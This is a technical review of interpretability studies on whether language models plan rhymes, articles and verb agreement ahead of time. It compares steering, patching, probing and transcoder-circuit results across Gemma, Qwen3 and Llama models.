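A larger vocabulary keeps more words as single tokens, which might help a model learn how each one sounds. Splitting words could also confound the steering experiment. If all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, the vector could swap one token for another, and the experiment would have little to do with sound. This seems to be uncommon. Of the words that rhyme with "rare", Gemma 2 splits only "flair", "glare" and "despair", and only "despair" ends in a token shared with another word in the family.

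The results barely changed when Maar and colleagues kept only the test lines whose last word is a single token in every model. Single-token words were slightly easier to rhyme, perhaps because they are more common. The researchers also compared the models' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Rhyming words were no closer together in the model families that performed better, and they were unusually far apart in the Gemma 3 1B models. The small Gemma's advantage over Qwen3 8B therefore doesn't appear to come from its embeddings, but training text and design remain possible explanations.

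### Answers that need "a" or "an"

To see whether the results extend beyond verse, Maar and colleagues built a set of 500 questions around 20 nouns. They paired each noun that takes "an" with a noun of the same general kind that takes "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". Each noun had 13 suggestive questions for computing the vector and 5 for testing it. They also wrote neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

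Steering towards "heart" in a question about an eye made the model more likely to answer "heart" and to write "a" before it. The articles shifted as expected in all 23 models. For suggestive questions, steering recovered only a fraction of the noun's normal frequency. The effect on the noun was stronger for neutral questions, particularly in instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that in a suggestive question the model holds its answer at several positions, so changing one of them is not enough.

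The shift in articles is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Every pair contrasts a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering vector, which is the difference between the two averages, may contain directions for both the article and the noun. It could then change "an" to "a" directly, without the model deriving the article from the noun it planned. Pairs of nouns that take the same article would be a control, since steering between them should not change the article.

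The researchers ran a smaller test on Gemma 3 27B that comes closer to separating the two. The model read a question such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and continued an answer that began "Now there". It had to write "is" or "are" before the number. Without steering, it chose the right verb nearly every time.

When the correct answer was 1 and the researchers steered towards 3, the verb changed to "are" in 52.8% of cases, but the number never changed to 3. When they steered from 3 towards 1, the verb changed in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. The first result looks more like a direct effect on the verb than a change of plan. The second depends heavily on a few questions. On the question about the keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58%. If that was one of the ten test questions with the answer 3, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%.

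The researchers also added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1" afterward, so the verb alone can't explain why the number changed. The vector must have altered a representation of the number in at least some cases, which is suggestive evidence of planning in one large model.

### Last word or line break

Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. Some also responded at the line break, in one or more middle layers, but the effect was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In both of these models, steering at the line break was slightly less effective than steering at the last word and produced similar planning scores. Ma and Rui later used patching to confirm the line-break site in Gemma 3 27B.

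Size doesn't easily explain where these two models plan. Gemma 2 9B has a site that Qwen3 32B, more than three times as large, lacks. The list of models on Manifund also includes Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. But the list predates the paper and includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama outside the paper's range, so it isn't a reliable guide to the final set. If the researchers did test Gemma 2 27B, it showed a weaker effect than Gemma 2 9B, which would be hard to explain by size alone.

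Instruction tuning doesn't explain the effect either, because it was pronounced in the base and tuned versions of both models. The site must therefore have formed during pretraining. Both models come from Google, which suggests that the cause is something in how Google designs or pretrains its models, though smaller Gemma models don't show the effect.

Tokenization is unlikely to explain why Qwen and Llama responded so weakly at the line break. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge a line break with a preceding comma into one token, but the first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end, so they would not contain the merged token.

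Features from sparse autoencoders are consistent with these results. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one feature is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active on the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. The researchers confirmed this pattern in a sample of 100 couplets. When they steered with this feature and another for words like "deep" at the line break after a line ending in "weep", 832 of 1,000 continuations rhymed with "night". In Llama 3.1 8B they found a similar feature for -ight words, but it was no more active on the line break than on words with a different rhyme.

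In the question-answering tests, steering Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions worked best at the question mark. Like a line break, a question mark is the same token whatever comes before it. These models can evidently respond to information added at a punctuation mark, even though they hardly respond to it at the line break in a couplet. So if architecture accounts for the difference in rhyming, it doesn't do so by preventing these models from using such positions altogether.

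### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues next looked for the parts of a model that carry the rhyme forward. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at the line break in layer 27 and chose points around the middle of the second line where steering had strongly changed the prediction. At each point, one continuation suited the old rhyme and another suited the new one. They measured the model's preference as the difference between the logits of the two continuations' first tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

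Two attention heads proved especially important, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. The researchers ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs that they would have had under steering. The share of the effect that this recovers is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where *d* is the logit difference, positive when the model prefers the continuation for the new rhyme.

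| First line ends in | Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation | *d* unsteered | *d* with two heads patched | *d* steered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy … | bathed in golden … | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

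In the first three cases, patching two heads was enough to make the new continuation more likely than the old one. In the fourth, the patch recovered 66% of the effect, but the difference stayed negative, so the old continuation was still more likely. Four examples are too few to show how often these heads matter, especially as the researchers picked points where steering had a large effect.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. Their output makes a real difference only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. Feed-forward layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into predictions of particular words. Gemma 2 9B therefore gets the rhyme from two places. Steering at the line break may be less effective because the unchanged last word still supplies the old rhyme.

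A separate experiment on Gemma 3 27B shows a similar overlap. The researchers blocked attention to the last word, the line break, or both, and measured how well the model rhymed and how often regeneration returned the rhyme. The model did poorly with both blocked but still planned well with only one blocked, though the regeneration score was highest when neither was blocked. The line break could substitute for the last word only if it could still attend to that word, so the researchers presumably blocked attention only from tokens in the second line.

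The two rhyming heads contribute little when Gemma 2 9B answers questions, and a head in layer 39 seems to matter most for that task. Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models also pass the rhyme through just a few heads.

### Is the mechanism universal?

For most of the 23 models, the evidence that they plan depends on steering at the last word in the lower layers. Like an early-layer patch on "fright", a vector that moves "wing" towards -ight may only change which word the model is rhyming with, and that would change the rhyme even in a model that improvises.

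*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* reports that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B has organized representations of phonemes, the units of sound in speech. It also identifies an attention head that promotes phonetic information in rhyming tasks, which it calls a "phoneme mover head". Such a head could retrieve the sound of the word to be rhymed just when the rhyme is due, without the model having planned the rhyme earlier.

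Maar and colleagues' definition does little to exclude this, because it requires only that the earlier representation encode properties of the goal word. Every word that rhymes with "wing" shares its final sound, so a model that represents this sound and later uses it to find a rhyme already meets that half of the definition. Whether the model counts as planning then depends on the other half, backward planning, so the regeneration results are the best reply to the objection.

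The steered lines lead to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines lead to the old one. If a model ignored the rhyme until the last word, its steered lines would be no more likely to lead to the new rhyme than to any other. The subject of the first line can't explain this, since that line is still about a bird's wing when the second one ends in "light". The vector might carry some meaning of its own, because many -ight words relate to light and darkness, and a line full of such imagery would tend to end in "light" or "night" anyway. But words in -ip or -oat share no such theme, and the close match across rhyme families in Gemma 3 27B suggests that meaning is not the whole explanation.

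The reply shows convincingly that the rhyme influences the words before it, which improvisation at the last word can't explain. But it doesn't show when the model selected the rhyme. A model could start the line without planning the rhyme, retrieve the sound halfway through and fit only the last few words to it. In the test, the word "golden" alone may be enough for the model to produce "light" again. Deleting the last three or four words instead of one would show how much the start of the line contributes. The token-by-token measures register changes near the start of some lines, but those changes don't necessarily help the rhyme.

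The results also concern the rhyme sound more than the specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, toward either "night" or "light" after a line ending in "tight". They computed the steering vectors at the line break, using couplets whose first lines led to one of the two words at least 80% of the time. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than it had on the rhyme family. The researchers suggest that planning a specific word may emerge as models get larger, but two models from different generations can't establish that. The results differ from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where injecting a feature for a single word often determined the ending.

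"Universal" is a fair description of the finding that the rhyme shapes the words leading up to it in all 23 models. It is harder to defend for the mechanism, because the researchers traced the heads involved in only one model. The position of the rhyme information also appears to vary, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that such details differ. All the models are transformers, and they come from only three developers. The finding itself also depends on how strict the test is. Hanna and Ameisen require steering to make the new rhyme more likely than the original line does, and they concluded that even large Qwen3 models don't plan backward in couplets.

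## Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The 23 models that Maar and colleagues steered came from several families, so they differed in design and training text as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen studied a single family, using five instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They added the 32-billion-parameter model in experiments that needed no transcoders. They concluded that planning increases with size, but how far this holds depends on the task. The 14B model usually chooses correctly between "a" and "an" by planning the noun that follows, but it seldom plans several words ahead in couplets.

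### An earlier claim about size

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already linked planning to size within a model family in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on a model's activations for the prompt to predict six properties of the upcoming response: its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question that the model explained first, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's view of a statement would match the facts. The probes beat chance on all six, and they still worked on prompts from a different dataset.

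To study size, Dong and colleagues probed ten chat models from four families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, for response length and the story's animal. Larger models scored higher within each family, but the pattern didn't hold across families. The researchers suggest that architecture may also play a part.

These scores may overstate the effect of size. Dong and colleagues searched for the best layer and probe size for each model, and larger models gave that search more layers and longer activation vectors. Larger models may also follow instructions more consistently, which would make their responses easier to predict. The researchers left for later work the question of whether the information influences the response.

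Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task on Qwen3 and found that probe scores did not rise steadily with model size. F1 scores were near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B models but below 0.5 for the others, including the 14B model. Their patching test changed the animal in fewer than 30% of the stories, and rarely to the other prompt's animal.

They doubt that the task requires planning, because the text before the animal's name would fit almost any animal. For example, one continuation has a "small, curious fox" dart into a garage, but "small, curious" could describe many other animals.

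The patching result doesn't settle Dong and colleagues' broader claim, because it covers only one of the six properties and one position in the text. Llama 3 8B, the only model in both studies, also responded to the patch more than the Qwen3 models did.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In Hanna and Ameisen's main task, the correct next word depends on the word after it. The prompt gives a finished definition and an unfinished one: "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". A model that ignores the noun will tend to write "a", which is much more common in English. Of the 458 definitions, 105 need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

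A second task uses 360 small subtraction problems, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. A third uses Spanish descriptions of 411 nouns, and the model must choose the article "el" or "la" to match the noun's gender.

The researchers measured recall, which is how often a model ranks a word first in cases that call for that word. Every model did well on the more common English words, "a" and "are", but recall on the less common ones depended on model size.

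| | 0.6B and 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of "an" | None | Partial | Partial, higher than 4B | Above 80% |
| Recall of "is" | Very low | Just below chance | Perfect | Perfect |

In Spanish, recall of "la" also improved with size, but no model exceeded 60%. Planning therefore doesn't appear at a single size, even for choices this simple. Recall may make the change look more abrupt than it is, because a small model that gave "an" a probability of 40% and "a" 50% would score the same as one that gave "an" a probability near zero.

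The small models' failures don't come from poor arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. Given the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But after an incorrect "is", the 14B and 32B models tended to write "1", changing the number to suit the verb.

This suggests that small models may encode the number early enough but enforce agreement too weakly for it to affect the verb. Larger models enforce agreement in both directions, so some of their advantage could come from better grammar instead of earlier planning. Recall alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers also looked inside the models.

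### How to build a transcoder circuit

A circuit is a graph of the features that led a model to its output on one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen built theirs with software that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe in detail. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, replacing each feed-forward layer with its transcoder. Add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output on this prompt stays the same.
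2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms.
3. Start from the output token and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to it. Repeat this for the features themselves, keeping at most the 7,500 most influential.
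4. Remove the weakest nodes and connections. Read the texts that most strongly activate each remaining feature, label it, and group similar features together.

The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \; e_t^{\top} M_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ is the direction that feature writes to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. The matrix $M_{s \to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry information from the source feature to the target feature. The result is exact as long as attention stays fixed.

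Hanna and colleagues warn that large error terms can hide part of the mechanism. Each circuit also explains only a single prompt, and there is no established way to combine many circuits into an explanation of a whole task.

### From "accountant" to "an"

In the 14B model's circuit for the financial-records prompt, features for accountants and accounting are active at the word "is", as is one that promotes words starting with "acc". They activate features that promote an article, and these raise the probability of "an". The accountant features seem simply to represent the word, and they aren't specific to planning.

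To test whether such features matter across the whole task, Hanna and Ameisen identified them automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and met one of two conditions. Either it promoted the planned word or the start of that word, or the planned word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

They then set a model's planning features to zero in examples it got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In examples it got wrong, they set the features to five times their normal value, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", presumably because a model can predict "a" by default. Changing randomly chosen features didn't produce the same improvement.

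Setting the features to zero is better evidence about how a model normally works than multiplying them by five, which puts them far outside their normal range. But multiplying them by five worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models already have connections from the noun to the article, even though they often don't use them successfully.

The planning features might have promoted "an" directly. If the direction for "accountant" happened to resemble the one for "an", strengthening it would raise the probability of both words. The researchers tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features by five now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote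 an article.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" is just the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kinds of intervention also worked. Their reply is reasonable for Qwen3, but in Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues often changed the verb in similar questions without changing the number, so the link between verb and number may differ between models.

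When the researchers activated the same planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't promote the article directly. It also means that backward planning requires both a representation of the future noun and surrounding text that calls for an article.

### Why the mid-sized models fail

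Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits in the 4B and 8B models "nascent". The planning features in these circuits might not become active, or they might lack strong connections to the features for the article.

Counts of active features support the first explanation. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have very few planning features active on "an" examples. The 4B and 8B models have many when they answer correctly and noticeably fewer when they fail. The 14B model also has many when it answers correctly, but only slightly fewer when it fails.

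The 14B model therefore seems to improve on the 4B model at least partly because it activates the planned word more reliably. This is evidence against the idea that only grammar improves with size, at least for "a" and "an". But the evidence is correlational. Some definitions may be harder than others, and a model that splits its probability between "accountant" and "bookkeeper" would activate fewer accountant features and also be less likely to write "an".

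### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

The article comes directly before the noun, so the task tests the shortest distance that could count as planning. To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen used couplets. They had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each model for the second line, taking the most probable token at each step. They used a pronunciation dictionary to check whether the endings rhymed.

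The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers accepted any ending with the same vowel sound, its score rose to about 80%. One first line was "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," and the completions show the difference:

| Model | Second line | Match with "root" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | And where the stars are born, they sing. | None |
| 8B | A love that time cannot undo. | Vowel only |
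| 14B | A love that grows in tender fruit. | Exact |

The researchers then built circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, they found a mechanism that brings in the rhyme late. For example, given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed," Qwen3 14B continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry activate. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending. Information about the "-ayed" sound then moves into the second line and eventually leads to "laid".

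Several interventions support this account:

- Strengthening the features that mark a line ending made the model finish the second line early. Reversing them made it continue well past the usual length.
- Reversing the same features at the end of the first line reduced exact rhymes to below 20% in all but the smallest model, although the text stayed fluent. The researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, so the normal rate was 100%.
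- Strengthening the features for an approaching line ending made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing them also reduced rhyming to below 20% in the larger models.
- Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, though less severely.

The last intervention is useful because transcoder circuits take attention as given. Changing the attention heads directly let the researchers check that part of the explanation.

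The mechanism differs considerably from the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "rabbit" at the line break influenced the whole line. It fits the patching results of Ma and Rui, who found that Qwen3 32B depends on the last word of the first line.

### Can a new rhyme change the whole line?

Hanna and Ameisen next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they reversed its rhyme features by multiplying them by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 14B model ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. This is a substantial effect, since the model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. The smaller models were harder to redirect.

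The researchers count this as forward planning. The label is generous, because the features represent a sound at the word that has that sound, and a change there would affect even a model that produced rhymes without planning them.

Steering also changed the second lines before they reached the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines randomly sampled without steering. The researchers then used their test for backward planning to see whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme. With steering still on, the model had to supply a new last word for both the original line and the steered one, and it reached the new rhyme about as often from each.

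The researchers also tested the models with the steering turned off. The models returned to the original rhyme almost every time when continuing from the original line, but only about 60% of the time from the steered line. The near-perfect score is mostly a result of the method, because the researchers had selected lines that rhymed, and a model that always takes the most probable token will usually repeat the word it wrote before. The score is therefore weak evidence that the original wording had prepared for its rhyme.

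The test found little backward planning, though the 8B and 14B results leaned slightly toward it. The test may miss weak planning because the steered first line was still present. The model could take the new rhyme directly from that line, regardless of the words in the second line. Maar and colleagues avoided this by hiding the first line, which could explain why they found that the rhyme influences earlier words in Qwen3, while Hanna and Ameisen found no clear benefit from those words.

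### Short phrases in stories

In a minority of the couplet circuits in larger models, features that promote one specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote it, often as part of a phrase like "in the night". This is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Hanna and Ameisen suspected that these features plan a short phrase instead of a whole line.

They tested the features outside poetry, in fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each model they chose the ten words with the most such features and strengthened those features to three, five or seven times their usual activation. In one story, a girl goes for a walk, sees a cat and starts to follow it. With the "night" features strengthened, she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "dream" features often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

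A successful output had to contain the chosen word, be coherent, and include earlier wording that prepared for that word. Claude judged coherence, and the researchers judged by hand whether the earlier wording had adapted to the chosen word. Larger models more often wrote the chosen word and adapted the earlier wording, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even for the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions.

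This is modest evidence that planning over short phrases increases with model size. Many of the successes are common word combinations, and a feature could promote "in the night" as a familiar phrase without the model having chosen "night" first. The results also varied with steering strength. Hanna and Ameisen describe their uncertainty as high.

### What the results suggest about training data

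They didn't train any models on different text, but some of their comparisons hold size fixed while the amount or kind of training varies. One is between the instruction-tuned models and their base versions. From 1.7B upwards, the base models were somewhat better at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is". No base model had high recall for "is", even though the base models could also identify the correct number.

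The researchers suggest that each version does better on the kind of text it was trained on. Definitions resemble ordinary pretraining text, while instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics. This is plausible, but pretraining also included a stage with extra science, mathematics and code, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The base models may have needed more practice with this kind of question, or the extra training may have changed something else. Instruction tuning didn't improve both kinds of planning, which complicates the proposal by Nainani and colleagues, based on code written by Gemma 2 2B, that such training refines planning in general.

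The Spanish results also suggest that training data may matter. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for the Spanish nouns, and changing those features had little effect. The features they did find often responded to the English word. In the task's example, the answer is "pulpo" ("octopus"). A feature for "octopus" doesn't specify the gender that determines whether to write "el" or "la", so the model also needs a connection to the Spanish noun. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the weak result to Qwen3's limited ability in languages other than English and Chinese.

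The transcoders may also have contributed. Neuronpedia lists a version of the Pile, a mostly English text collection, as the dataset for one of the Qwen3 4B transcoders. If the transcoders were trained mostly on English text, they may represent Spanish nouns poorly even where the model represents them well. But this can't explain the models' low recall of "la", which the researchers measured without transcoders.

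Results were better in Chinese, a language in which Qwen3 performs well. Chinese speakers must put a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The correct measure word depends on the noun, so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose it. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences and replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and this rate generally rose with model size.

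About half of this effect remained when they held the other features fixed. The circuits also often lacked features for a specific measure word. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for cows may directly promote the word used for counting livestock. The Chinese result is therefore weaker evidence of backward planning than the one for "a" and "an", and the test used only ten sentences.

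### Why planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen propose that models learn to plan only after they have used up easier ways to reduce their loss, the penalty in training for giving the correct next token a low probability. Always choosing "a" is easy to learn and usually right. To do better, a model must represent the coming noun, connect it to the article and use that connection only where an article belongs. This improves its predictions only for the minority of nouns that take "an".

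A circuit for articles doesn't help with verbs or rhymes, so the model has to learn each kind of planning separately. The researchers therefore expect planning to appear first in the common tasks that most affect the loss. They expect larger models to have room for planning in more tasks. They add that training always supplies the correct earlier words, which may reduce the pressure to plan.

The hypothesis fits the order they observed, in which short-range agreement develops before couplets and works better in English than in Spanish. But they studied finished models of different sizes and didn't follow any model through training. A small model might fail because it lacks the capacity for the circuit, or because it needs longer training to learn it. Tracking one model's planning features as its loss falls would test the proposed order more directly.

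They expect larger models to plan over short phrases more reliably. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that size improves every kind of hidden planning. It tests whether a model can find a path through a graph in one pass, without writing intermediate steps. More capable models improved mainly in the number of branches they could handle, and less in the number of steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given a few examples in the prompt, reached seven steps. The comparison with couplets is loose, because rhyming doesn't require repeating the same search operation many times.

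### What else changes with size

The Qwen Team used the same tokenizer for all the Qwen3 models and trained them on the same corpus of about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. Differences in tokenizer or pretraining text therefore can't easily explain the trend. But training the larger models on that text took more compute, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more training compute.

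Some design choices also change. The total number of transcoder features in the table is 163,840 per layer times the number of layers.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 40 | 64 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| One matrix for input and output tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transcoder features, in millions | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.6 | None |

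The 4B and 8B models have the same number of layers and heads, so differences in those can't explain why only the 8B model always chose "is" correctly. The 4B model uses one matrix both to read tokens and to score its output, while the 8B model has a separate matrix for each. The improvement could come from this change instead of the extra parameters. Separate matrices can't explain the further improvement in "an" at 14B, since the 8B model already has them.

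The instruction-tuned models also differ in their later training, which makes the 32B results harder to compare with the rest. The Qwen Team trained those up to 14B partly to imitate larger Qwen3 models, and gave the 32B model a longer training process of its own. The base models went through neither process, and the 14B base model also chose "an" more than 80% of the time, so success on that task doesn't require the later training.

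The transcoders are another possible source of error. Each has the same number of features regardless of model size, but larger models generally have wider residual streams, which can hold more information. The transcoders may therefore miss more of what a larger model represents, in which case the feature counts underestimate how much planning grows with size. The 14B model's extra layers have the opposite effect, because they give it 43% more transcoder features in total than the 0.6B model, and so more chances for one to count as a planning feature.

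The evidence for an effect of size is strongest for articles and verbs, where the effect appears in the models' output as well as in their features. It is uncertain whether this effect extends beyond Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen point out that their work is hard to repeat on other models because similarly capable ones lack transcoders. Patching needs no transcoders, so Ma and Rui could compare Qwen3 directly with Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

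## Where the rhyme is held in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3

In an ICML workshop paper, Ma and Rui compared 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters: six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma 3 and four of Llama 3. They first trained probes to find where the coming rhyme is readable, then patched the same positions to find where the model uses it. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, but patching there changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B.

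### Reading the coming rhyme from the activations

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 1,200 couplets for the probes, with prompts that asked for varied subjects and rhymes. Ma and Rui cut off the second lines and had each model write its own, always taking the most probable token. They then trained a separate probe for each layer and position to predict the rhyming token that the model later wrote. They scored each probe on whether that token was among its top five predictions and whether it predicted the right rhyme, according to a pronouncing dictionary.

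A negative control used 1,200 passages of ordinary text from the Pile, with probes trained to predict the token a fixed distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyme comes eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probe at the line break did far better than such a guess. The models therefore don't carry readable information about distant tokens in every kind of text.

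The control is imperfect because the eighth token of an ordinary passage could be almost anything, while the first line of a couplet fixes the sound of its rhyme. Comparing positions within the same couplets is more informative. Probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break clearly beat probes at the first tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The information is therefore concentrated at the end of the first line, where attention heads can retrieve it later, rather than building up as the rhyme approaches.

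To compare sizes, Ma and Rui measured the gap between two probes and took the layer where it was largest:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{\ell}\,\left(a_{\ell,0} - a_{\ell,1}\right)$$

Here $a_{\ell,0}$ is the accuracy of the layer-ℓ probe at the line break, and $a_{\ell,1}$ is its accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, and its 95% interval was above zero at every size. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the interval included zero for all models up to 8B, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

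They conclude that in all three families the rhyme becomes more readable at the line break as models grow. The evidence is good for Gemma 3. In Llama 3 the trend depends on one model, because there is none between 8B and 70B, and in Qwen3 it depends on the largest models. Taking the best layer also slightly favours large models, because they have more layers where a big gap could appear by chance. With 200 test couplets, chance could add several percentage points, but hardly enough to explain the rise in Gemma 3.

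Comparisons between model families are less reliable. The probe predicts a single token, and Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps more rhyming words whole than Qwen3's or Llama 3's. When a tokenizer splits a word, the probe has to predict a fragment, which may be harder. This difference could explain part of Gemma's clearer signal.

### Replacing the activations at the line break

The patching experiments used five pairs of first lines, which ended in "doom" or "dread", "bliss" or "joy", "dark" or "night", "grief" or "pain", and "fright" or "fear". The words in each pair are close in meaning, so swapping them changes the rhyme but leaves the subject almost the same. Ma and Rui drew 20 continuations per pair, or 100 for each position and layer.

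The published prompts also supply the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that" after the line about fright. The model did not choose those words, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a new rhyme would have changed them. Patching the tested tokens in the second line never produced the new rhyme.

One version of the experiment replaced the activations at a position in every layer at once. The table gives the share of continuations that took the new rhyme, with 95% intervals in brackets, for 11 of the 14 models.

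| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% (0–5) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% (43–62) | 2% (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% (28–47) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% (69–85) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% (49–68) | 2% (1–7) |
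| Llama 3 8B | 79% (70–86) | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |

The column for the last word mostly measures how well a model rhymes, since patching every layer at "fright" amounts to typing "fear" into the prompt instead. Even then, Qwen3 0.6B almost never produced the new rhyme. A patch can't redirect a rhyme that the model doesn't attempt, so we can learn little from this model's result at the line break.

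Gemma 3 12B is a much better test. It used the new rhyme 90% of the time when the last word was changed, but never in 100 continuations when the line break was changed. In Gemma 3 27B, changing the line break produced the new rhyme 67% of the time, and changing the last word produced it 85% of the time. Changing the line break therefore had nearly four-fifths of the effect of changing the last word, even though "fright" was still in the model's input.

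Ma and Rui say that Gemma 3 27B is the only model whose interval at the line break excludes zero, but in their own figures the lower bound is 1% or 3% for seven other models. This error has little effect on the conclusion, since none of those other models got above 7%. An interval of this type excludes zero as soon as one continuation in 100 succeeds, and a line can land on the new rhyme by chance. The rate at which this happens in unpatched models would be a better baseline than zero.

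Probes can partly read the rhyme at the line break in every size of Gemma 3, and they do better as the models grow, but patching that position has practically no effect until 27B. Probes can also read the rhyme there in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, yet patching it changes almost nothing. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the information. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up the sound of the rhyme only as a by-product of attention.

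The patch could also fail because the model reads the rhyme from both places and follows the last word when the two differ. Patching one layer at a time helps to tell these cases apart.

### The handoff near layer 30

When a researcher patches "fright" at layer 10, every later layer reads the new word at that position. But the first ten layers have already copied some information about the old word to other positions, and the patch doesn't change those copies. By patching at successively later layers, she can find the layer after which the computation no longer depends on the word itself.

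In Gemma 3 27B, patches at the last word work well in the early layers, then lose most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break begin to work at about the same depth and peak at layer 33, where 63% of continuations take the new rhyme (interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. By layer 30 the model has copied the rhyme to the line break, and later layers read it mainly from there.

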